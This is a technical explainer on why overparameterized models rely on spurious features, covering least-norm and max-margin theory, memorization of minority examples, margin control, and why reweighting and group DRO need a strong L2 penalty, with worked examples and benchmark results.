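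The least-norm solution can mix both features, so the full proof covers every classifier that separates the data. Theorem 1 assumes that:

- at most 1 training example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, and there are at least 100 such examples
- σ²_core ≥ 1
- σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600², which keeps memorization from being too cheap

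Then, for every N above some threshold, the max-margin classifier has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than random guessing. The result applies to both average-loss training and reweighting, since both converge to the max-margin solution.

Without noise features, however, reweighting reaches a worst-group error below 1/4 when the training set is very large, the minority share is exactly 1 in 2,001, σ²_core = 1 and σ²_spu = 0. The model can't memorize the minority examples, and reweighting gives errors on them more weight in the loss, so the model has to use the core feature.

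The proof's conditions are far from any of the benchmarks. They require at least 200,000 training examples and a minority share no more than one-hundredth of that in Waterbirds. With 200,000 examples, the noise in the spurious feature can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.06, compared with at least 1 for the core feature. But the mechanism also operates without these conditions, in much less extreme data. In simulations with a 10% minority, Sagawa and colleagues found that extra capacity harmed worst-group accuracy when the spurious feature was sufficiently more reliable than the core one.

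### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, of which a share p = 5% are minority examples. The spurious feature equals a, with no noise. The core feature is y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each example also has its own noise direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The loss is squared error, which keeps the algebra simple, so a perfect fit means a score of exactly y on every training example. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm.

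Let s be the weight on the spurious feature and c the weight on the core feature. These two produce a score of s·aᵢ + c·xᵢ on example i, where xᵢ is its core feature. Memorization has to supply the rest, and because each private direction has length 1, the coefficient αᵢ equals the missing amount. The squared norm is therefore

s² + c² + Σ (yᵢ − s·aᵢ − c·xᵢ)², summed over all examples.

The sum is the penalty for memorization. The other two terms add up to less than 1 in every case below, so they hardly matter.

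With the proxy alone, each majority example is short by 1 − s and each minority example by 1 + s. The sum of squared shortfalls is smallest at s = 1 − 2p = 0.9, where it equals 4p(1 − p)n = 190. With the core feature alone, the smallest expected sum is n/2 = 500, at c = 0.5. The proxy gives the smaller sum until p reaches 14.6%, where 4p(1 − p) = 1/2.

The least-norm solution uses both features:

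| Solution | Weight on spurious feature | Weight on core feature | Memorization cost | Part of cost from minority | New majority examples correct | New minority examples correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0.90 | 0 | 190 | 181 | 100% | 0% |
| Core alone | 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 25 | 84% | 84% |
| Least norm | 0.76 | 0.16 | 160 | 129 | almost 100% | 0.01% |

The least-norm model classifies all 50 minority examples in the training set correctly. A new minority example has its own private direction, but training has put no weight on it, so the prediction depends only on the two shared features. The spurious feature pushes the output 0.76 toward the wrong answer, while the core feature pushes it an average of 0.16 toward the right one. The prediction is right only when the noise in the core feature exceeds 3.7 standard deviations, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. The model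 misclassifies more than half of new minority examples until the minority share reaches 19%.

People often recommend a preference for small weights to guard against memorization. In this example, that preference does minimize total memorization, which is why the model follows the proxy. The model can fit all the training data with the smallest weights by using the proxy for the 95% of examples it covers and memorizing the rest.

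In the formula, the memorization term is the sum of the squared errors that the two shared features leave. A small model with only those two features and no way to memorize would minimize the same sum if it were trained on average loss. The large model's zero training error hides this similarity, because memorization cancels the errors on training examples but not on new ones.

### A penalty that nobody added

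The formula, with its s² and c² terms, is that of ridge regression (squared loss plus an L2 penalty) applied to the two shared features. A large model with no penalty therefore behaves on new data like a small model with one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general version of this for random-feature models, which pass the inputs through a fixed random layer and train only the weights that follow. When such a model has many more weights than training examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with an L2 penalty that stays above zero even when λ = 0.

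They also worked out how the penalty affects reliance on the spurious feature. They measure reliance by how strongly the model's output still varies with the true label after they replace an example's core feature with one drawn at random. In their data, the label depends only on the core feature and some label noise. With more examples than weights and no penalty, linear regression has zero reliance on the spurious feature on average. As λ increases from zero, reliance increases too, up to some threshold. Under conditions that include plentiful data, the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is still increasing. Tuning the penalty for average performance will therefore produce a model that relies on the proxy to some extent.

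Beyond the threshold, the measure falls again and eventually reaches zero. This fall does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the model's outputs toward zero, and a classifier that predicts by the sign of its score can still make the same mistakes with smaller scores.

The size of the hidden penalty depends on the nonlinear function applied after the random layer. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 with tanh, and the model clearly relied on the spurious feature at λ = 0. With a function much closer to linear, the penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost disappeared.

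### Evidence that memorization matters

If a network can rely on the proxy only because it memorizes the exceptions, then a network that cannot memorize should end up relying on the core feature. Bayat and colleagues tested this with a linear model in which the core feature fully tracks the label but the spurious feature is five times larger. The two features agree in 90% of the training data. Without noise specific to each example, the model first used the spurious feature and got the majority right, but it could reduce the remaining loss only by shifting to the core feature. The final model did well on both groups. With the noise, the model instead memorized the minority examples and failed on new minority examples. Bayat and colleagues also proved that both outcomes hold in the limit of large training sets, given enough noise features and a large enough spurious feature.

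They looked for the same thing in a network trained on Waterbirds by estimating each training image's self-influence. This is how much the network's probability for the image's correct label would fall if the image were left out of training. A high value suggests that the network has memorized the image, because training on the other images alone would make it less likely to predict the correct label. Under average-loss training, minority images had higher self-influence than majority images. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that small weights are the reason.

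Memorization can be harmless, even in a linear model. In a regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues varied the size of the noise features. When these were small, the model learned the true function and used the noise features only to fit the random errors in the targets. When they were ten times larger, the model learned only part of the function and memorized much of the rest. By the formula above, making the noise features ten times larger reduces the squared weight norm needed to memorize an example by a factor of 100.

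### What if the core feature is perfect?

In the 2020 theory and the worked example, the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature adds useful information. The best possible classifier for the training distribution in the worked example would combine the two and still misclassify 68% of minority examples. Relying on the proxy is therefore partly a sensible response to the data. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature need not always be the noisier one. They suggest that a core feature could instead be accurate but complex, so that using it takes larger weights.

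Many benchmark tasks seem to have an accurate core feature, such as the bird itself in Waterbirds or hair color in CelebA. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks use the proxy in such cases, even though the core feature alone could bring the loss to zero.

Their linear data have a core feature that equals the label exactly. The spurious feature, B times a with B = 10, agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. The other 298 features are Gaussian noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 epochs, it classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its accuracy was about 90% on new majority examples and 30% on new minority ones. The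 training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled. A two-layer network trained on similar data also scored below 40%.

This classifier has only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so it couldn't have memorized the whole training set. It only needed to memorize the roughly 100 exceptions, and 298 noise features are enough to fit those.

The core feature predicts the label perfectly, but the spurious feature is B times larger, so relying on it takes a weight of only 1/B instead of 1. The network can then correct each exception through that example's noise vector. The correction has to move the score by 2, and the noise vector's squared length is about d, the number of noise features, so each exception adds about 4/d to the squared norm of the weights. With k exceptions, the proxy strategy has a squared norm of roughly 1/B² + 4k/d, compared with 1 for the core feature. The proxy strategy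 has the smaller norm when there are many more noise features than exceptions.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if n is large enough, k is less than a tenth of the training set, d ≥ C₁k log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k). That solution's accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. However, the constants in the proof imply that C₁ is at least in the hundreds of thousands. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment with 300 features, so the evidence for that case is empirical.

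The worked example behaves the same way if its core feature is small instead of noisy. If the core feature is always right but only one twentieth the size of the spurious feature, the least-norm fit draws 0.61 of its score from the spurious feature and 0.32 from the core feature, and it misclassifies every new minority example. A model using only the core feature would make no mistakes. So the 2020 explanation doesn't depend on a noisy core feature, as long as something else increases the norm needed to use that feature.

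Puli and colleagues also tried an L2 penalty on their linear data, this time with 800 features. A coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%. Smaller coefficients made no difference, and larger ones made accuracy worse than with no penalty. Their explanation is that when the weights have to stay small, the model gets a lower loss from the large spurious feature than from the core feature.

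### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the proxy to the max-margin solution, which requires every margin to be large enough but lets some be much larger than others. A model that relies on the proxy typically has larger margins on majority examples than on minority ones, while a model that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. They prove that in their linear data, if there are more examples than features, the only classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples is the one that uses the core feature alone.

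They call the resulting approach margin control. It changes the loss so that it falls as the margin grows, reaches a minimum, and then rises again. They tested four such losses:

- spectral decoupling, an earlier method, adds λ times the squared score to the logistic loss
- marg-log adds λ log(1 + score²), which grows more slowly
- σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and mirrors it beyond that point
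- σ-damp multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, before computing the logistic loss

On the linear data, margin control brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it. The two-layer network also reached 100%. They then trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the spurious attributes are mentions of demographic groups. None of these runs used group labels in training. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, depended on whether they chose the settings with group labels in the validation set or without them:

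| Training loss | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without | CivilComments, with labels | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average logistic loss | 70.8 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 78.2 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
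| σ-damp | 78.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 65.6 |

Every margin-control loss beat the ordinary loss in every column. However, each result is an average over only two runs, and the standard deviation for the ordinary loss on CelebA with validation labels was 9.4 points. The best Waterbirds result is also well below the 91.4% that tuned group DRO reached with group labels in training.

The theorem doesn't explain these gains by itself, because it requires more examples than features and the networks are overparameterized. As Puli and colleagues recognize, many different models have equal margins when there is enough capacity to memorize. The least-norm fit in the worked example gives every training example a margin of exactly 1, yet it relies on the proxy. Puli and colleagues also used weight decay in all their networks, and they suggest that a norm penalty works better when it is used to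 choose among equal-margin solutions than when it is combined with the ordinary loss.

The assumption that the core feature predicts the label perfectly is also only approximately true. Puli and colleagues themselves show CelebA images of blond people labeled "not blond", and Waterbirds has wrong labels too.

Puli and colleagues' results suggest another way that strong regularization might help. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, which used large values of both, the loss stayed near 0.4 for both the majority and the minority, in training and in testing. Puli and colleagues argue that large values make training unstable enough to keep the margins from growing, which imitates margin control. They support this by comparing the loss curves of only two runs, so the explanation is plausible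 but not demonstrated. It is also incomplete, since the strong penalty in the 2019 experiments lowered worst-group accuracy under average-loss training on both image datasets.

### Do shortcuts persist when margins are controlled?

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the max-margin preference isn't the only major cause. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks the kernel stays fixed during training, so one can split the network's output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. Under squared loss, the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

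They worked out the patterns for linear networks on data that form clusters. Cluster k has a share πₖ of the data, a center μₖ and some spread around it. If the centers are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²,

where V is the average variance within the clusters. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the centers are equally far from zero, so the network learns majority clusters first.

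Speed alone wouldn't explain the final model, since slower patterns could catch up. Lim and colleagues therefore also derived the weight on each cluster's direction after training with squared loss has converged. Its size is

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

Suppose the centers have length 1, each majority cluster has 47.5% of the data and each minority cluster has 2.5%. With V = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. With V = 0.1, they are 0.83 and 0.20. The imbalance in the final model thus comes from unequal cluster sizes combined with variation within the clusters. In a small nonlinear network trained on four clusters in two dimensions, changing the cluster sizes likewise moved the decision boundary only when the clusters were spread out.

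Their reply to Puli and colleagues concerns spectral decoupling with a very strong penalty. The penalty makes all the scores small, and for a small score f the logistic loss is close to log 2 − yf/2. With a penalty written as (λ/2)f², the total is then, apart from a constant,

(λ/2)(f − y/(2λ))².

This is squared loss with smaller targets. Shrinking every target by the same factor doesn't move the decision boundary, so the model makes the same predictions as one trained with ordinary squared loss. That model still favors the larger clusters, so strong margin control doesn't stop the model from relying on the shortcut.

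This is consistent with the theorem about equal margins because the data differ. Puli and colleagues assume a core feature with no noise, and training with squared loss would also produce a model that relies on that feature if there were more examples than weights. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy, much as the core feature is in the 2020 theory, so no linear rule can give all examples the same margin.

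Their experiments on real images are less decisive. They started with a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained it on Waterbirds and CelebA with the logistic loss, squared loss and spectral decoupling. For each dataset, they defined a group's "shortcut label" as the network's most common prediction for that group. On Waterbirds, this label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. Under all three losses, the networks' predictions matched the shortcut labels slightly more often than the true labels, about 83% versus 82% of the time on Waterbirds and 95.3% versus 95.1% on CelebA. But the experiments used shortcut labels chosen to match the predictions, so these labels had some advantage from the start.

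Similar averages could also hide the gains that Puli and colleagues found. Waterbirds on land are about a ninth of the test images, so a gain of ten points on them would raise the average by about one point. Lim and colleagues also fixed the penalty at 0.1, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned a separate target score for each class. Lim and colleagues' experiments show that networks can still rely on shortcuts under margin control, but not that margin control has no effect.

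Pretraining changed the outcome more than the loss did. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in a dataset where 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. The network relied on color when it started from random weights, but mostly on species when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs. On their kernel measure of how easily a network can learn a label, color was easier from random weights and species was easier after pretraining. Which feature is easier to learn therefore depends on what the network has already learned, as well as on the data.

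## Why does weighting minority groups need a strong penalty to have any effect?

Reweighting and group DRO aim to reduce reliance on the proxy by making errors on the exceptions count more in the loss. But a network that can fit every training example tends to end up with much the same solution however the examples are weighted.

### Weights whose effect fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10. They weighted the two classes in 17 ratios, the powers of two from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs. The test images were split evenly between the two classes. Early in training, the networks assigned far too many test images to the class with the larger weight. This imbalance then shrank, more slowly at more extreme ratios, and for most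 ratios the split of predictions became indistinguishable from that of a network trained without weights.

The networks' predictions for individual images also became more similar. For each ratio, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks with different random starting weights, and on average 82% of the 17 votes gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same ratio but different starting weights, the agreement was 78%. Majority voting removes some random variation, which tends to raise the 82% figure, but the class weights don't seem to have changed the predictions much more than the random starting weights did.

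The effect of the weights also faded with 5% of the training labels flipped, with the Adam optimizer, and in BERT models trained to recognize paraphrases. BERT took more than 100 epochs to converge with the more extreme weights. People usually fine-tune it for three or four epochs, so they may stop while the weights still have an effect.

Byrd and Lipton then tried adding regularization. An L2 penalty with a coefficient λ of 0.001 restored part of the class weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not. They found the L2 result awkward because the effect of the class weights now depended on λ, which has no obvious connection with them. For example, someone who wants errors on dogs to count four times as much has no rule for choosing λ.

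Byrd and Lipton found that class weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs without any L2 penalty in a ResNet with batch normalization. The effect disappeared when they removed the normalization, and they could not explain why. The ResNet-50 in the group DRO experiments also has batch normalization, so weighting may have kept some effect there even at the default penalty.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, trained the same network design for 500 epochs with weight ratios up to 128:1. The effect of the weights disappeared by about epoch 230. With balanced training data, as before, L2 restored some of the effect and dropout did not. Vo then removed images from one class, so that the other outnumbered it by up to 16 to 1, and weighted the loss to compensate. The weights did not correct this imbalance, with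 or without L2.

This result does qualify the claim, because the imbalanced case is closer to the problem of minority groups. But it rests on three runs per setting and one penalty strength, 0.001. The weights were also milder than the most extreme ones in the balanced test. Vo suggests that the different training set sizes might be responsible and calls for more experiments. The evidence from group weights is more favorable. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that a stronger L2 penalty lowered worst-group error in overparameterized models trained with reweighting, though it also raised average error somewhat. The stronger penalty made little difference in models too small to fit their training data.

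### Why the weights drop out of the final solution

When an example's margin m is large, its logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by a weight q gives

q × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log q)).

Weighting an example by q has the same effect as subtracting log q from its margin. For a weight of 256, log q is about 5.5, so training raises that example's margin about 5.5 higher than it otherwise would. This matters a lot when the other margins are around 5 but very little when they are around 500. On separable data, the margins keep growing as long as training continues.

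This is why the max-margin solution doesn't depend on the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent, the weight vector of a linear classifier is

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the least-norm solution. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. Weights on the examples can change ρ(t), but they leave ŵ as it is, so their share of the total shrinks toward zero.

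Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the weighted case. They proved that the distance between the classifier's direction and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest margin that a weight vector of length 1 can achieve, and M limits how extreme the example weights can be. D measures how far those weights are from the ones that the max-margin solution places on the examples, which are nonzero only for examples with the smallest margin. The example weights appear only in the numerator, so they can affect how fast the model approaches the max-margin solution but can't change that solution. Giving hard examples more weight makes the approach faster.

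For neural networks, their Proposition 3 shows that as the L2 penalty shrinks toward zero, the smallest margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible value, whatever the example weights. The margin is measured after scaling the network's parameters to length 1. The proof requires that the network can separate the training data and that its output scales with a power of its parameters, as in ReLU networks without bias terms.

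The same reasoning explains the difference between L2 and dropout. An L2 penalty of fixed strength stops the network's weights from growing forever, so margins stay finite and a shift of log q continues to matter. Early stopping also ends the growth, but dropout doesn't. Xu and colleagues warn that restoring the influence of the group weights doesn't guarantee better results on new data, because the penalty also changes the margins.

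They also consider linear models that can't separate the data. In that case, the example weights permanently affect the part of the solution that comes from the inseparable examples. Such a model has to make some errors, and changing the weights changes which ones it makes.

### How soon does the effect disappear?

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues describes very slow convergence to the max-margin solution. The smallest margin grows like log t, so doubling it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Byrd and Lipton trained their cat and dog networks for about 625,000 steps, which has a logarithm of about 13. If the linear formula applied to these networks with no large constants, a weight of 256 would still shift a margin of about 13 by 5.5, which is not negligible. The formula fits their observation that the effects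 of extreme weight ratios take longest to fade, but convergence to the max-margin solution is probably not the only reason the effects of moderate weights fade within a few hundred epochs.

The logarithmic formula is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam tends toward different solutions, but Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of the weights fade with Adam too.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes a model in which the weights affect only the order of learning. The model replaces the network's internal features with freely adjustable vectors, one per training example, and uses squared loss. Because the vectors are free, the model can always fit every label, with or without weights. Training fits the labels one pattern at a time, and each pattern takes a time inversely proportional to its strength in the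 data. If half the classes have R times as many examples as the others, learning to distinguish the small classes from one another takes √R times as long as learning to distinguish the large ones, or about 3.2 times as long when R = 10. With weights proportional to one over the square root of class size, the slowest pattern takes 1.13 times as long as the fastest when R = 10, and the ratio stays below 1.42 for any R.

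The same order appeared in a small convolutional network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but confused the two rare ones until about step 183. With weights, it had improved about equally on all the distinctions by step 70. Early stopping therefore ends training while the weights still matter. The theoretical model has only labels and no inputs, so it can't show whether the network will classify new examples correctly. The experiment also concerns rare classes rather than groups that break a correlation.

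### Weights that change during training

Group DRO keeps changing its weights, so results about fixed weights don't cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes every method that, at each step, assigns weights to the training examples and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This class includes average-loss training, ordinary reweighting and group DRO.

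Their Theorem 1 applies to a linear model trained with squared loss when the model has more parameters than training examples and no training input is a linear combination of the others. If the training loss goes to zero, the model converges to a solution that depends on its starting point and the training data but not on the example weights, even if those weights change at every step.

In a linear model, the gradient of the loss on example i is the input xᵢ multiplied by a number. An example weight changes only that number, so every training step still adds a linear combination of the n training inputs to the model's parameters. The total change from the starting point is therefore also a linear combination of those inputs. Fitting all n labels exactly gives n equations for the n coefficients, and because the inputs are linearly independent, the equations have only one solution. Training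 that reaches zero loss from the same starting point thus ends at the same parameters, whatever the example weights.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 weights. Without a penalty, average-loss training, reweighting and group DRO reached the same weights. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the training loss still went to zero and the three methods agreed. With a coefficient of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the methods reached different weights.

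The result extends to very wide neural networks. Their weights change so little during training that they behave almost like linear models whose features are the network's gradients at the starting weights. Without a penalty and with squared loss, the predictions of any two methods in the class become identical as the width goes to infinity.

Theorem 6 covers training with the penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the vector of the network's starting weights. If penalized training with any example weights ends with a mean training loss below ε, then in the limit of infinite width, its prediction on any new input of length at most 1 differs from that of unpenalized average-loss training by at most a constant times √ε. A penalty that barely raises the training loss therefore barely changes the predictions, whatever the example weights.

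The corresponding result for classification, Theorem 9, is considerably weaker. It compares the penalized network with the max-margin solution of the linear approximation, f_MM, and uses the logistic loss. If the training loss ends below ε, the two give a new input x the same label whenever

|f_MM(x)| > C / √(−log 2ε),

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The right side falls very slowly. For ε = 0.01 it is 0.51C, and for ε = 0.000001 it is still 0.28C. Over the same range, √ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The theorem leaves open the possibility that weights change many predictions near the decision boundary even when the training loss is tiny.

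Zhai and colleagues conclude that regularization must significantly lower training performance to help. But their theorems are about loss, and a network can have a noticeable loss while classifying nearly every training example correctly, as the network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty did on Waterbirds. The theorems also give only a necessary condition, so a penalty strong enough to raise the training loss can still produce a bad model.

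The theorems for networks also depend on extreme width, a small learning rate, a random start with the output layer set to zero, and no early stopping. The group DRO experiments instead used networks with ordinary widths and pretrained starting weights, and their penalty pulled weights toward zero rather than toward θ₀. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may behave differently, and that existing methods with early stopping can beat average-loss training on some easy tasks. They add that even early stopping has not produced significant gains on realistic benchmarks.

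### Short of a perfect fit

Between a model that can fit everything and one with far more examples than parameters, weights lose their power gradually. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied models with fewer parameters than examples, which is common when people retrain only the last layer of a network. They assumed two classes with Gaussian features and used squared loss. Let π be the minority class's share of the data and δ the number of parameters per example. The usual weight for a minority example is (1 − π)/π, but the weight that gives both classes the same test error is

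(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

With a minority of 20% and one parameter for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. The required weight goes to infinity as δ approaches 2π, where the model has twice as many parameters as there are minority examples. Beyond that point, no weight brings the minority's error down to the majority's. For a minority of 5%, this happens once the model has one parameter for every ten examples, far fewer than it needs to fit all the data. In tests on images from CelebA and CIFAR-10, the best weight also rose with the number of parameters per example.

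Loss weights have an effect only if some training loss remains. A strong penalty is one way to ensure that, but language-model pretraining also ends with the training loss well above zero. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture with seven times as much general text as mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics, with the data unchanged, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, but an 11-point gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that loss weights don't matter in large networks.

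### The worked example with weights and a penalty

The dataset of 1,000 examples from the previous section, with its 5% minority and one private noise direction per example, is simple enough to show exactly how λ and the weights interact. Let qᵢ be the weight on example i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The training objective is

Σ qᵢ × (error on example i)² + λ‖w‖².

As before, the weights s and c on the spurious and core features leave a shortfall of

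rᵢ = yᵢ − s·aᵢ − c·xᵢ.

The private direction can supply any amount αᵢ of this shortfall, and doing so adds αᵢ² to the squared norm. Example i therefore contributes

qᵢ(rᵢ − αᵢ)² + λαᵢ²

to the objective. This is smallest when αᵢ = rᵢ × qᵢ/(qᵢ + λ). If λ is much smaller than qᵢ, the model memorizes almost the whole shortfall. If λ is much larger, it memorizes almost none of it. Putting the best αᵢ back into the objective leaves a problem in s and c alone:

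minimize Σ [qᵢλ/(qᵢ + λ)] rᵢ² + λ(s² + c²).

The factor in square brackets is the effective weight of example i on the two shared features, which determine the predictions on new data. When λ is tiny, the factor is close to λ whatever qᵢ is, so all the examples count equally and the solution is the least-norm fit from the previous section. When λ is large, the factor is close to qᵢ, and the weights have their intended effect.

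Group-balanced weights give half of the total weight to the 50 minority examples and half to the 950 majority examples, so each minority example has a weight of 0.01 and each majority example about 0.00053, a ratio of 19 to 1. The table shows the results for these weights and for equal weights of 0.001, using expected values for the noise in the core feature.

| λ | Effective weight ratio, minority to majority (group-balanced) | Training examples correct (group-balanced) | Error on new minority examples (group-balanced) | Error on new minority examples (equal weights) |
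|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.002 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 10⁻² | 10 | 93% | 26% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹ | 17 | 86% | 17% | 99% |
| 1 | 19 | 84% | 16% | 70% |

Weighting the minority 19 times more heavily has almost no effect at λ = 10⁻⁶, because its effective weight is only 0.2% higher. At λ = 0.1, the effective ratio is 17 and the minority error is 17%, close to the 16% that a classifier using only the core feature would get.

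Training accuracy is a poor guide to whether the penalty is strong enough, as the row for λ = 10⁻³ shows. The model still classifies every training example correctly, but the mean squared error has risen to about 0.05 and the minority error has already fallen to 78%. Most of the improvement comes at larger values of λ, where the model starts to misclassify training examples.

Along with this improvement, strengthening the penalty from λ = 10⁻³ to λ = 0.1 raises error on new majority examples from 0.3% to 15%, because the model stops using a feature that predicts their labels perfectly. The increase is large here because the core feature is so noisy. On Waterbirds, where the bird itself predicts the label much better, the strong penalty lowered group DRO's average accuracy by less than one point.

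The formula also partly answers Byrd and Lipton's question about how to choose λ. The weights act at nearly their full ratio only when λ is well above the largest weight, which is 0.01 here, so more extreme weights need a stronger penalty. If each private direction had a squared length of σ² instead of 1, λ/σ² would replace λ in the effective weight, so examples that are easier to memorize also need a stronger penalty. In a deep network, nobody knows the equivalent of σ², and batch normalization breaks the simple link between λ and what the network can fit, so people have to tune λ on validation data.

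### What the penalty and the weights each contribute

With equal weights, even a strong penalty does little for the minority in this example. At λ = 0.1, the model misclassifies 99% of minority examples, both in new data and in its own training set. Memorizing the 50 exceptions would now add more to the penalty than it would remove from the loss, so the model leaves them wrong and keeps using the proxy for the other 950. Average-loss training with the strong penalty on Waterbirds failed similarly, with low worst-group accuracy in both training and testing.

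A much larger λ eventually reduces the error on new minority examples, but only to about 46%. At that point, the penalty has shrunk all the weights so far that each is proportional to how well its feature matches the label on average, which is 0.9 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature.

For average-loss training, a penalty can even start the problem, as it did in the linear regression of Bombari and Mondelli.

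Results from larger networks provide some evidence that penalties discourage memorization in general. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the gap between training and validation loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased in language models with a billion parameters. That gap is an average over all the text, so it can't show which examples a model has stopped memorizing or what rule it applies to them instead.

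The penalty and the weights therefore do different jobs. The penalty makes memorization expensive, and the weights determine whose errors count most.

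## Do larger networks rely more on spurious correlations?

A larger network has more ways to memorize training examples, so extra size might undermine reweighting much as a weak penalty does. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in a 2020 paper and found that larger models did much worse on minority groups when trained with reweighting. When training minimizes average loss instead, small models already do badly on minority groups, and later experiments found that larger ones usually do no worse and sometimes do better, particularly if they are pretrained.

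### Larger models trained with reweighting

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10, a small image network, from scratch at widths from 1 to 96, where width scales the number of channels in each layer. On Waterbirds, they ran each image through a pretrained ResNet-18 with fixed weights, converted the output into m random features, with m ranging from 1 to 10,000, and trained a linear classifier on those features. The CelebA networks had the default penalty of λ = 0.0001, and the Waterbirds classifiers had no penalty.

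On both CelebA and Waterbirds, the largest models had lower average test error than the smaller ones but higher worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy). The narrowest CelebA network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As the networks got wider, their worst-group training error fell to zero and their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best classifier had only 90 random features, with a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. No classifier that fit all the training data had a worst-group test error below 42.4%. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had classified every training example in those groups correctly.

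The same paper repeated the experiments with average-loss training and with simulated data. Worst-group test error came out as follows:

| Data | Reweighting, best small model | Reweighting, models with zero training error | Average-loss training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% at large widths | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

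Large models trained with reweighting did about as badly as models trained on average loss, so the extra size seems to have removed the benefit of reweighting.

The worked example from the last two sections shows the same pattern. Training on average loss fails at either model size, and without a penalty, group-balanced weights help only a model too small to memorize the training data. Whether size appears harmful therefore depends on the training objective.

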